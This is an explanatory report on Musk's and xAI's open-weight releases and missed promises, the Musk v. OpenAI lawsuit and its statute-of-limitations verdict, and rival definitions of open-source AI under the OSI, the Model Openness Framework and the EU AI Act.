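(The hardware and size figures for Grok 2 come from two copies of its model card, xAI's *Grok 2* on Hugging Face and xAI's *Grok 2* on a Dell site.)

### The Grok 3 promise

In the same post of August 2025, Musk wrote that Grok 3 "will be made open source in about 6 months", or around late February 2026. On February 8 someone asked him on X whether Grok 3 would be opened, and he answered "Yes". This only repeated his earlier pledge, though TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026) says the pledge was fulfilled by his answer.

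SpaceXAI does not seem to have released Grok 3's weights. On September 23, 2026, its GitHub page listed nine public repositories, and the only model among them was Grok-1. That doesn't prove that Grok 3 is still closed, because the company put Grok 2's weights on Hugging Face instead. The most direct statement that Grok 3 is closed comes from a weak source. Daily News' *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3* summarises a Reddit discussion from about a year after the promise, in which users complained that the model was still unavailable.

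Musk publicly announced both earlier releases of weights, and the press covered them. Grok 3 has had no comparable announcement, so he almost certainly missed his deadline, and by early December 2026 the release was more than nine months late.

In April 2026, about two months after his deadline for open-sourcing Grok 3 had passed, Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI, which he later lost. Financial Express reports that OpenAI's lawyer asked him whether he would open-source Grok 4.1 and 4.2, and he replied that there were plans to. The lawyer argued that Musk was not committed to running an open-source company. The lawyer was there to argue OpenAI's side, but Musk's answer did little to rebut him, since Musk had already missed the Grok 3 deadline and the report mentions no date for the later models.

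The lawyer also asked whether xAI had distilled other companies' models, meaning trained on their outputs, to make Grok. Musk answered, "Partly." xAI's own licence for Grok 2 forbids outsiders from using that model's outputs to train rival models.

### Grok Build and the code of X

The company's largest release of code in 2026 followed a privacy complaint. Grok Build is a coding agent, a program that uses an AI model to read, write and run software on a user's computer. In July users found that it could upload the entire folder they were working in to xAI's cloud storage. Willison (2026) reports in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source* that one user who ran it in his home directory said it had uploaded his password database, documents and photos. Musk promised to delete all the uploaded data. On July 15 the company published Grok Build's code under the Apache licence, and Willison presumes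 it was trying to win back trust.

Opening a coding agent is very different from opening the model behind it. When a user asks Grok Build to fix a bug, the tool works roughly like this:

1. It collects the request, its own instructions and the relevant files into one long text.
2. It sends that text to a model, which at the time was normally Grok 4.5 on the company's servers.
3. The model sends back an answer, which may include an instruction to edit a file or run a command.
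4. Grok Build carries out the instruction, adds the result to the text and sends it back to the model, until the job is done.

SpaceXAI's *Grok Build is Now Open Source* (2026) lists the code for the first, third and fourth steps, the user interface and the system for adding extensions, but not the model. Outsiders can see how the tool prepares a request and what it does with the model's answer, but they can't run Grok 4.5 themselves, fine-tune it or study its weights.

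For the privacy complaint, though, the tool's code was the right thing to publish. Willison looked through it and found parts of the old upload system still there but seemingly disabled. One upload function now just returned an error. Users could not easily have checked this if the tool had been closed. But the code runs on users' computers, so it can't show what happens on the company's servers, and users still had to take Musk's word that he had deleted the files already there.

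Infobae reported that developers could now run Grok Build on their own machines without usage limits and without their code going to outside servers. That is true only if they supply their own model, such as gpt-oss. If they use Grok 4.5, the tool must still send their code to SpaceXAI for processing.

The company also kept control of the project. Vaughan (2026) points out in *Grok Build Goes Open Source* that it switched off the GitHub features outsiders would use to report problems or propose changes. People can copy and modify the roughly 840,000 lines of code, but they have no say in the official version.

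OpenAI had already opened the code of its coding agent, Codex. Willison found that Grok Build contains tools adapted from Codex, apparently in keeping with Codex's licence. Musk's company was therefore catching up with OpenAI on open coding tools, and OpenAI's openness had helped it do so.

During the same dispute, after Altman had called Grok Build's uploads "concerning", Musk made the much larger promise that X would publish its entire codebase "with no exceptions" (Mullick, 2026, *Elon Musk pledges to make X open source after Grok backlash*). NDTV Profit reports that on July 25 he said every line of code "touching the X system" would become open source in August and that outside auditors would review it.

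In late September, SpaceXAI's GitHub page had the code that ranks posts in X's "For You" feed, but not the code for the rest of the platform. X could have published more under another account, but there is no report that it did, or that auditors have reviewed the code. Musk appears to have missed this deadline too.

Even the feed's code may be less informative than it seems. Mullick notes that researchers criticised earlier releases for leaving out AI components that influence the ranking. Someone reading that code could follow the steps without knowing how the model scores a post, much as someone reading Grok Build's code can't see how Grok 4.5 arrives at an answer.

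### Delayed openness or a double standard

SpaceXAI's newest models are commercial products. It launched Grok 4.5 on July 8, 2026, and sold API access at $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, according to CNA. Grok 4.6 followed on August 12, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). LLMBase's *SpaceXAI AI Models* now lists Grok 4.7 as the flagship. The company does not appear to have released the weights of any of the three. In November 2026 Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, appealed for Grok to be opened, and there is no known public reply.

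Musk's company also sells access to OpenAI's closed models. SpaceX bought the coding tool Cursor and renamed it Grok Build, which is also the name of the agent whose code SpaceX opened in July. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* reports that under a deal announced on December 2, the former Cursor will offer OpenAI's GPT-6 models, with stronger protections governing how SpaceX may use their outputs.

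Musk's defenders can say that xAI earns money from a model while it is new and opens it to everyone later. OpenAI appears not to have done this even with GPT-3. Its gpt-oss came with a more permissive licence than Grok 2, but it was never OpenAI's best model, whereas Grok 2 had been xAI's best the year before xAI opened it.

Musk's defenders can also argue that selling closed models at xAI doesn't contradict his lawsuit. The terms he claimed to have attached to his donations applied to OpenAI as a charity, not to xAI, which was a company with investors.

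That defence doesn't apply to what he said outside court. He criticised OpenAI for being "closed source" and told it to return to open source, but none of his own company's current models meets that standard. If opening a model a year or so late is good enough, his complaint about OpenAI's closed models is mostly about how long OpenAI waits to open them.

The delay argument also depends on the company continuing to open its old models. When Futurism accused Musk of a double standard in February 2025, xAI had opened only Grok-1. It later opened Grok 2, which weakened the charge, though the licence was restrictive. xAI has released no other weights in the more than 15 months since, and Grok 3, which it replaced long ago, still appears to be closed.

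## Whether Altman and OpenAI broke a promise

OpenAI may have broken its word to the people who funded it, worked for it or believed its public statements, even if Musk's record at xAI shows that he has a double standard.

Musk usually complains both that OpenAI closed its technology after promising to share it and that its leaders turned a charity's assets into private wealth. The emails between the founders weaken Musk's complaint about closed technology, but they don't excuse OpenAI's conduct towards anyone else. No court has decided whether the founders misused the charity's assets.

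### What each side argues

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, according to the January 2026 *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, available on FindLaw. He paid $5 million a quarter at first, and also covered $12.7 million of office rent. The money went to a nonprofit that said it would seek to open-source its technology and would not exist for anyone's private gain. A decade later, OpenAI's strongest models are closed, and the company built on the nonprofit's work has been preparing to go public at a valuation of up to $1 trillion, according to the University of Western Australia.

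In March 2018, Altman told Microsoft about plans for a commercial venture. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wondered in an internal email whether OpenAI's big donors knew about them. He couldn't imagine that they had funded an open effort so that OpenAI could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back". Scott had no reason to take Musk's side, and Microsoft later invested billions in OpenAI.

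OpenAI answers that "open" meant sharing the benefits of AI, and that Musk knew this. In a reply published on March 5, 2024, days after Musk first sued, OpenAI (2024) wrote that he "understood the mission did not imply open-sourcing AGI". It pointed to the free version of ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people used, as a way of spreading the benefits. OpenAI also argues that Musk attached no conditions to his gifts, wanted to run a for-profit OpenAI himself, and sued only after starting a competitor.

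### The January 2016 emails

On January 2, 2016, three weeks after OpenAI launched, someone emailed Musk to warn him that open-sourcing AI was not "some sort of panacea" for safety and could be "actually very dangerous". The sender's name is blacked out in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, but commentators usually take the sender to be Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind.

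Musk forwarded the warning to Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. Sutskever replied within the hour. He agreed that open-sourcing everything could help someone unscrupulous build an unsafe AI, and wrote that it would "make sense to start being less open" as the technology advanced. He wrote that the lab's name meant everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, "but it's totally OK to not share the science". He added in brackets that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes". Musk answered "Yup" five minutes later.

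When OpenAI quoted this email in 2024, it ended the quotation at "not share the science..." and left out the words about recruitment, though a note pointed readers to the email itself. The omitted words are awkward for OpenAI because they suggest that at least one founder saw openness partly as a way to hire people and expected to drop it later.

The exchange is good evidence against Musk, who can't easily claim that he expected OpenAI to publish everything forever when he had agreed in writing that it should not. Still, he gave a one-word reply to an email that made several points. Neither man mentioned profit, and Sutskever's reason for secrecy was the danger of advanced AI, so Musk did not agree that OpenAI could keep secrets to stay ahead of competitors.

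The email is much weaker evidence of what OpenAI owed other people. If a gym advertises free classes while its owners privately plan to charge for them later, the members haven't agreed to pay. OpenAI's other donors, who gave more than $90 million, over twice what Musk gave, could read the launch post but not the email.

Researchers also gave up pay to join. In February 2016 Brockman told Musk that OpenAI was offering new hires a salary of $175,000 and an annual bonus of $125,000. One candidate was making $800,000 a year at Facebook and was worried about the pay cut. The founders thought openness was one of many reasons people joined OpenAI, and Sutskever's email shows that he expected the openness to be temporary.

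OpenAI gave the public some warning that it would hold some things back for safety, both on its early "About" page and in its 2018 Charter. Anyone who joined or donated after reading the Charter had little reason to expect full openness, but OpenAI had not mentioned competition or revenue as a reason for secrecy.

Whether OpenAI broke a promise about openness depends on which promise is meant. Altman's 2015 statement that anything the group developed would be available to everyone had proved false by the time OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private. The certificate of incorporation is too vague for a clear answer because it includes the qualifier "when applicable".

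OpenAI most clearly broke a promise on its "About" page: "We will not keep information private for private benefit." Sutskever said in 2023 that OpenAI was withholding the details of GPT-4 mainly because of competition. OpenAI's defenders could reply that a lead over competitors serves its mission and so isn't a private benefit. But a company could defend almost any trade secret that way, so the promise would rule out almost nothing.

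While Musk was still co-chair, OpenAI had also begun to retreat from its promise to encourage researchers to publish papers, blog posts or code. On January 31, 2018, Brockman wrote to Musk, "We don't encourage paper writing", in an email that OpenAI (2024) published in December 2024. OpenAI had not fully abandoned the promise, because it was still releasing code and blog posts. But Brockman told Musk about the change more than a year before OpenAI had a for-profit company.

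### The 2017 talks about a for-profit

By 2017 the founders believed they needed far more money than donors would give. Sutskever estimated in July that they could build AGI with less than $10 billion of hardware, an enormous sum for a lab with 55 employees. The next day, Brockman reported Musk's view that the nonprofit had been the right choice early on but "may not be the right one now".

The emails and messages that OpenAI published trace what followed:

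- In early September, Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, told Brockman that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about owning 50% to 60% of a new for-profit.
- On September 13 Musk wrote that he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company", though he said this would change quickly. He expected to end up with about 25% of the influence on a large board. OpenAI says he also wanted to be chief executive.
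- On September 15 his wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc.
- On September 20 Sutskever and Brockman objected that the plan could give Musk "unilateral absolute control over the AGI".

Musk replied to that objection in nine minutes. "Either go do something on your own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit," he wrote, and said he would stop funding OpenAI until the others made a firm commitment to stay. Altman answered that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!"

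Musk therefore had no objection in principle to turning OpenAI into a for-profit, at least while he expected to control it. That makes it hard to take his later outrage at face value. But after the plan failed, he told the others to keep the nonprofit or leave, and they told him they would keep it. As a donor, he can still hold OpenAI to the arrangement it chose, even though he once proposed a different one.

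OpenAI chose which emails to publish in 2024, but the lawsuit revealed Brockman's private notes, which are much less flattering to the company. According to the order on FindLaw, Brockman asked himself in September 2017, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" In November, after he and Altman had reassured Musk, he wrote that he and Sutskever really wanted a "b-corp", meaning a for-profit with a social mission, and that "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie." He also wrote that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit" from Musk and convert it without him, and called doing so "pretty morally bankrupt".

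Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers wrote that a reader could take these notes to mean Brockman intended to deceive Musk. The notes at least show that he doubted his own assurances, but not that he had settled on a plan. OpenAI announced its for-profit 16 months later, not three. By then Musk had left the board and told the others that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

In these emails the founders argue about shares, board seats and who would be chief executive, and hardly mention open-sourcing. If Musk had given his money on condition that OpenAI stay open source, he had an obvious chance to bring it up while they were designing its successor.

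### How the charity's work became a company's

In early 2018 Musk wanted to attach OpenAI to Tesla, and he left the board when the others refused. On March 11, 2019, OpenAI announced its own for-profit, OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company controlled by the nonprofit. Investors could earn a return up to a fixed limit, and anything above it would go to the nonprofit.

The limits were high. The order on FindLaw puts the overall cap "north of $250 billion", which the company had to pay out before the nonprofit received any of the remaining profit. Microsoft invested in three main rounds:

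| Microsoft's investment | Amount | Most it could receive |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising 20% a year from 2025 |

A profit cap that rises 20% a year more than doubles in four years. The cap might still have mattered if OpenAI had made the vast profits its founders thought AGI could bring, but otherwise investors would have taken nearly all the profit.

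After creating the company, OpenAI moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property out of the nonprofit. The core of the complaint about private gain is that donors had paid for the early research, and investors and employees could now profit from it.

OpenAI told Musk part of this at the time. Altman sent him draft terms in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019, and Musk asked only that OpenAI make clear he had no financial interest in the company. Altman also told him that investors knew "they should never expect a profit". That may have been a fair warning about a risky investment, but someone who didn't know the size of the cap could have taken it to mean that investors had no chance of a big profit. The judge found no evidence that Altman had told Musk the details of the cap or the extent of the transfer.

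The for-profit company also led directly to less openness. Under its 2019 deal with OpenAI, Microsoft got the exclusive right to sell one of OpenAI's models for a year, during which the model could not be open source. OpenAI had therefore accepted a contract that forbade something its certificate said it would seek to do. The for-profit structure alone did not require closed models, because OpenAI could have raised money on other terms, as companies that release open-weight models do.

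The October 2025 restructuring replaced the capped-profit arrangement with a public benefit corporation owned by shareholders. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received 26%, Microsoft 27%, and employees and other investors 47%. According to the University of Western Australia's analysis, the foundation controls the company "in form", but OpenAI is in practice "a profit-seeking enterprise with a charitable shareholder".

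OpenAI can answer that the charity did very well. At a valuation of $1 trillion, a 26% stake would be worth $260 billion, nearly 2,000 times all the donations OpenAI received from 2016 to 2020. After the judge sent the case to trial, OpenAI told Bloomberg Government that the foundation was "already one of the best resourced nonprofits ever".

The nonprofit once owned all of the technology and now owns about a quarter of the company. That isn't enough to show whether the exchange was fair, because a charity may sell or share its assets for a fair price, and the technology would be worth far less without the billions that investors put in. To decide whether the price was fair, a court would need to value what the nonprofit gave up in 2019 and again in 2025, a question the jury in Musk's case didn't reach.

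### What Musk had to prove

Musk first sued in a California state court on February 29, 2024. He withdrew that case in June, the day before a hearing on whether to dismiss it, and filed a new one in federal court in August. OpenAI counts 26 claims against it in the second case. The judge dismissed 13, including breach of an express contract, false advertising and racketeering, and in October 2025 Musk gave up his claim of an implied contract with OpenAI.

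That left breach of charitable trust as the main way to argue that OpenAI had to stay open. A charitable trust exists when someone hands over property intending it for a particular charitable purpose, and the recipient can't later use it for something else. Musk's case rested on two conditions he said he had attached to his gifts, that OpenAI be open source and that it be a nonprofit.

OpenAI replied that Musk had made ordinary donations, which a charity may spend on any of its work. Its lawyers pointed out that its tax filings and audited accounts listed no restricted gifts of this kind. They also cited the nonprofit-law scholar Evelyn Brody, who wrote in 2007 that the legal rules Musk relied on cover restricted gifts but not gifts for a charity's general purposes. They argued that Musk had given up any right to sue by donating through intermediaries, including funds run by Fidelity and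 Vanguard that legally owned the money before OpenAI got it.

When Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring before trial, she called the trust's existence "a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. In January 2026 she rejected the argument about intermediaries and ruled that a gift can create a trust even when its purpose matches what the charity already does. Her example was a donation to a research hospital "to support medical research". The parties disputed whether Musk had attached his two conditions, so she sent that question to trial.

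Much of the evidence for the open-source condition was Musk's own account. He testified before the trial that by 2017 he suspected the others of wanting "a closed-source maximum-profit entity", but agreed to keep paying once he understood that OpenAI would continue as a "nonprofit open-source company". His continued payments are consistent with that account, but his "Yup" in 2016 is hard to reconcile with it.

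At the three-week trial in April and May 2026, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo argued that OpenAI abandoned its commitments to open-sourcing and safety after Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023 and instead "enriched investors and insiders". Sarah Eddy, for OpenAI, said Musk's gifts came without conditions, so he had no trust to enforce. Both arguments are in Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI's lawyers also questioned Musk about his own closed models.

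Musk asked the court to make OpenAI and Microsoft pay as much as $150 billion to a charitable trust and to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure (Fortune, 2026). He won neither, but the requests bear on his motives. He wasn't seeking the money for himself, though breaking up OpenAI would have helped xAI.

### Why the verdict left the question open

On May 18, 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, all nine jurors agreed that Musk had sued after the deadline set by the statute of limitations, a law that limits how long people have to sue. The deadline protects people from having to defend old decisions after memories have faded, and it stops someone from waiting to see how a venture turns out before objecting to it. For claims like Musk's, the period for suing can start when a person discovers the harm or should have discovered it.

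IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* gives the cut-off dates, and Chakraborty, in *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits*, describes how the jurors filled in the verdict form:

| Claim | Against | Cut-off date | Jury's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | Altman, Brockman, OpenAI Foundation | August 2021 | Too late |
| Unjust enrichment (keeping a benefit that in fairness belongs to someone else) | The same three and OpenAI's for-profit company | August 2022 | Too late |
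| Helping to breach the trust | Microsoft | November 2021 | Skipped |

Musk's fraud claims, which the judge had allowed in January, were not on the form.

Musk argued that OpenAI had changed gradually and that he learned the full extent of it only in 2023. There was plenty of evidence that he learned it earlier. In 2017 he suspected he was being "swindled". He received the draft terms for the for-profit in 2018 and the announcement in 2019. In September 2020, after Microsoft licensed GPT-3, he wrote publicly that this seemed "like the opposite of open" and that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI.

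That last comment is one of the best pieces of evidence that Musk cared about openness before he had a competing company, but it also makes his position difficult because he made it almost a year before the first cut-off date. OpenAI had closed its technology in public, so the more plainly it had broken a promise, the harder it was for Musk to say he hadn't noticed.

The jury's decision was advisory. In American federal courts, judges usually decide disputes about trusts and the return of unfair gains, but a judge may ask a jury for its view of the facts. Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict at once and dismissed the claims, saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it. Musk called her a "terrible activist Oakland judge" who had used the jury as a "fig leaf", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). His accusation is hard to reconcile with her decision to let his main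 claims go to trial over OpenAI's objections.

After finding that the first two claims were filed too late, the jurors followed the form's instructions to skip everything else. They did not decide whether a charitable trust existed, whether openness was one of its terms, or whether Altman and Brockman had breached it. They also did not decide on OpenAI's defence that Musk had acted badly himself. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, that defence included the claim that he had tried to hire away OpenAI's employees for a competing business.

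Both sides overstated the result. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt said the verdict showed that the suit was a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", but the jurors made no finding about Musk's motives. Musk wrote that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by "stealing a charity" and that "[t]he only question is WHEN they did it!", though the jurors had not found that either.

### Views from outside the feud, and the appeal

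Some former OpenAI employees share Musk's complaint but not his commercial interest in it. In April 2025, twelve of them filed a brief in the case through the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, arguing that OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit roots. They could speak from experience about what the nonprofit's promises meant to staff. But they were a small, self-selected group, and their brief was mainly about the nonprofit structure, so it is weak evidence of how most employees felt about closed models.

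California's attorney general declined to join Musk's suit the same month. State attorneys general are the main enforcers of charity law and can act for the public even when a donor has no case. The refusal to join did not clear OpenAI, because an attorney general can have many reasons for staying out of a private lawsuit.

The University of Western Australia's analysis describes the verdict as being about "timing, not purpose". That is accurate, but the finding on timing undermines part of Musk's story. If he knew or should have known about the changes years earlier, he can't also have been in the dark until 2023.

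Musk said after the verdict that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, because the ruling would set "a precedent to loot charities". There is no confirmed report that he has done so. Some headlines have caused confusion because xAI filed an appeal against OpenAI in July 2026. MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that this appeal is in a separate case, in which xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets.

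If Musk appeals, the judges will first have to decide whether to uphold the finding that he sued too late. If he wins on that point, they will probably send the case back to the trial court, where he will still have to prove that he gave his money on condition that OpenAI stay open.

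## Competing definitions of an open model

If an appeal sends Musk's case back for trial, the court may have to decide what "open source" means for an AI model. The founders didn't define it in 2015. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne et al., 2024) noted that there was still no agreed definition in March 2024, the month after Musk first sued. Several definitions now exist, and they classify even OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b differently.

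### Why weights are not source code

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) is the standards body that maintains the definition of open source software. Its rules require developers to release a program in the form a programmer would prefer for changing it. Otherwise a company could publish only the version that computers run, which people can copy but can't easily read or alter.

The OSI's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* about AI uses the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, as its example of ordinary software. People wrote the kernel's source code, developers can read and change it, and anyone can reliably rebuild the working program from it.

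A model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. OpenForum Europe's *OFE statement on the release of OSI Open Source AI Definition 1.0* argues that permission to modify a model is not enough, because a person can't understand the model by looking at it. Users also can't rebuild a model without its training code and data, and according to the OSI, even its creators have trouble repeating the training reliably.

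But weights aren't much like a finished program either, because developers often fine-tune a model from its weights, whereas programmers seldom alter a finished program directly. The best form for making changes depends on the change. Fine-tuning requires the weights, but a researcher who wants to see how a model would differ if it were trained without novels needs the training data and code.

White and colleagues argue that open-source licences suit code but not weights, which are data and belong under open-data licences. The OSI takes no position on whether copyright covers weights, and expects courts to make this clearer over time. White and colleagues also cite a count in which about 65% of models on Hugging Face had no licence, which leaves users without clear permission to do anything with them.

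### The Open Source AI Definition

The OSI released its Open Source AI Definition on October 28, 2024, after two years of work, according to BigDATAwire (2024). An AI system qualifies if anyone is free to:

- use it for any purpose without asking permission
- study how it works and inspect its components
- modify it for any purpose, including to change its output
- share it, modified or not, for any purpose

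These freedoms come from the free software movement, but the list of materials people need to exercise them is new. The Open Source Initiative requires the weights, the complete code used to train and run the system (including the code used to process and filter the data), and "data information" detailed enough for a skilled person to "build a substantially equivalent system".

The OSI applies the same requirements to "open source weights" as to whole models, so a release that contains only weights never meets them, however permissive its licence.

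What the developer must do with the training data depends on the law that applies to it. The OSI's published answers describe four cases:

- **Data that anyone may copy and pass on:** the developer must share it.
- **Data that people can inspect in public:** the developer must say where to find it, and describe it in case it disappears.
- **Data that people can get from someone else, perhaps for a fee:** the developer must say where to get it.
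- **Data that nobody may share, such as medical records:** the developer must describe it in detail, including how it was collected.

The definition itself is slightly weaker than the OSI's explanation of it. For publicly available data, the definition requires only a list and directions for obtaining the data, while the explanation adds a duty to share it.

The OSI does not certify individual models, but volunteers tested the definition on several while the OSI was developing it. Pythia, Olmo, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5 passed. Meta's Llama 2, Microsoft's Phi-2, Mistral's Mixtral and Musk's Grok failed. Grok-1, the only Grok model with public weights when the OSI released the definition, had an acceptable Apache licence, so it must have failed because xAI had withheld required components.

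### The dispute over training data

Many critics think the OSI requires too little of developers. BigDATAwire called the lack of a requirement for open training data a gap that will eventually need to be filled. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports the critics' main argument, that withholding training data amounts to withholding source code because the weights encode statistical patterns drawn from the data.

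The freedom to study a model is also less useful without its training data. To check whether a model scored well on a test because the answers were in that data, a researcher needs to search the data itself. The developer's description of it is not enough. Rebuilding the model from similar data may not help, since the new data might not contain the answers.

The OSI replies that the law often allows a developer to train on data but not to share it. Copyright and privacy rules can both have this effect, and some Indigenous communities protect their knowledge in ways that are incompatible with open licences. National laws also differ, so a developer may be confident that a text is in the public domain at home but not elsewhere. The OSI says that requiring all the data would have confined open source AI to a "tiny" niche of models trained only on open data.

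It also argues that people don't necessarily need the original data to change a model. Volunteers in its consultation ranked the code for training and data processing as more important for this. For example, a hospital could use a detailed description of another hospital's records to build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients' records, then train a new model on it.

The legal argument for withholding training data is convincing for medical models, where publishing the data would harm patients. It's less appealing when a developer has trained a chatbot on pirated books, which it also can't lawfully share. But the OSI would still require that developer to disclose where all its data came from. That could expose the piracy, so the exception would be little help to a developer trying to hide it.

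The argument that a strict definition would limit open models to a tiny niche is weaker. That would be inconvenient, but a model without its training data is just as hard to study even if most other models lack theirs too. The size of the niche also varies by field. Smith and colleagues cite Boltz-1, a biology model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whose creators released its training data and matched the best performance in its field.

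The OSI says other organisations can set stricter standards by adding requirements to its own. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* welcomes the definition but considers the open-source perspective insufficient for questions about data. AI developers now treat almost any material as potential training data, so the rules also matter to people who share textbooks, research papers and cultural collections.

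### Classes and grades of openness

OpenForum Europe wants to keep a yes-or-no test for openness, because open source has always worked that way and blurring the test could disrupt innovation that builds on shared work. A yes-or-no label is also easy to use, since a company that sees it knows what it may do with the software.

White and colleagues instead use a ranking that separates completeness (how many parts of a model the developer has released) from openness (whether the licences let people use those parts freely). The label "partly open" would hide the difference between a developer that publishes every part but forbids commercial use and one that publishes only the weights but allows any use.

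Their Model Openness Framework lists 17 items and has three classes, from least to most complete:

1. Class III, Open Model, covers the model's architecture, its final weights and basic documentation.
2. Class II, Open Tooling, adds the code and tools for training, testing and running the model.
3. Class I, Open Science, adds the training data and the rest of the research record.

Each class includes everything below it, so a developer can't make up for missing training code by publishing an excellent paper.

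White and colleagues' framework has strict licence requirements. They classify the language model BLOOM as only "source-available" because its licence restricts how people may use it. BLOOM came from a project with more than 1,000 contributors in 66 countries, according to *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025). White and colleagues count GPT-J, another language model, as open because it has an Apache licence.

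An April 2024 draft of the OSI's definition used 11 of the framework's components, according to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024). The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, uses the framework as the reference for its guide to AI openness, according to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026).

Other researchers grade openness more finely. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) describes a system by Andreas Liesenfeld and colleagues that assesses 13 components, including the licence and the documentation of the architecture and data. Irene Solaiman uses six levels, from fully closed to fully open. The 2024 framework on foundation models also covers the computing infrastructure beneath the model and the product built on top of it.

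Grades show differences that a yes-or-no test doesn't, such as between a model with no documentation and one that lacks only its data. But an overall grade can mislead, because a model might do well on 12 of 13 components and still be useless to a researcher who needs the thirteenth.

### The legal test in the European Union

The open-source label has legal consequences in the European Union. The EU's AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, but exempts open-source releases from some of these duties. The European Commission (2025) explained the exemption in guidelines published on July 18, 2025.

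A developer that qualifies doesn't have to:

- keep technical documentation ready for regulators
- prepare information for companies that build the model into their products
- appoint a representative in the EU if it is based elsewhere

Even a developer that releases a model openly must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content used for training. The reasoning is that an open release makes a model fairly transparent, but public weights reveal little about the training data or whether the developer respected copyright.

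To qualify for the EU's open-source exemption, a developer must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use. The licence must let people obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model for free. Developers don't have to release the training data or code, so many models that fail the OSI's test can qualify.

The Commission lists licence terms that forfeit the exemption:

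- limiting the model to research or non-commercial use
- forbidding people to redistribute it
- requiring an extra licence once a product has more than a certain number of users
- requiring a separate commercial licence for particular uses

A model also loses the exemption if its developer gives it free to academics but charges businesses, or offers it only on a website that charges for access or shows advertisements. Collecting users' personal data in return for access counts as payment too, unless the developer uses the data only to keep the model secure. But the developer may sell optional support or a premium version with more features. OpenAI can therefore sell access to better models without losing the exemption for gpt-oss.

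The EU allows some safety restrictions that the OSI does not. Under EU rules, an open licence may forbid uses that would seriously endanger public safety, security or fundamental rights, as long as the ban is proportionate and doesn't unfairly target particular users. The OSI requires the freedom to use a system "for any purpose", which rules out such a ban. A licence like BLOOM's, which forbids a list of harmful uses, might therefore meet the EU's standard but not the OSI's. Grok 2's ban on training other general-purpose models would probably meet neither, since it protects xAI from competitors rather than the public from danger.

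The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, meaning models powerful enough to cause harm on a large scale. The law presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. That is 100 times the 10²³ operations above which the Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose.

This follows from the reason for the exemption. Publishing a model's weights makes the model more transparent but no less dangerous. People can examine the weights without learning whether the developer tested for dangerous abilities or did anything about them.

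People who fine-tune an open model usually don't take on these duties. As a rough guide, the Commission treats them as the provider of a new model only if they use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, and ordinary fine-tuning uses far less. If they exceed that threshold with a model that has systemic risk, their version is legally presumed to have it too.

The EU's Digital Omnibus regulation, which amended the AI Act, took effect on July 27, 2026. None of the main changes listed in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) affects the open-source exemption. They include later deadlines for high-risk systems and a ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent. The law firm dates the guidelines on general-purpose models to 2026, but describes the same exemption as the 2025 text.

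A bigger change for developers came on August 2, 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine them. Before then, wrongly claiming the exemption carried little financial risk. The Commission's AI Office still plans to talk with companies first and use its formal powers if that fails, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

### gpt-oss and Olmo under each test

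Olmo is a series of language models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American nonprofit. Smith and colleagues describe Ai2's models as fully open source, so the series is useful to compare with gpt-oss-120b.

| Component | gpt-oss-120b | Olmo |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Public | Public |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | Terms acceptable to the OSI's volunteers |
| Training code | Private | Public |
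| Training data | Private | Public |

The two releases differ only in the training code and data. The tests disagree about gpt-oss because they give those two items different importance.

| Test | gpt-oss-120b | Olmo |
|---|---|---|
| Open Source AI Definition | Fails | Passes |
| Model Openness Framework | Class III at best | Probably Class I |
| Solaiman's six levels | Near the open end | At the open end |
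| EU exemption | Qualifies, unless it has systemic risk | Qualifies, unless it has systemic risk |

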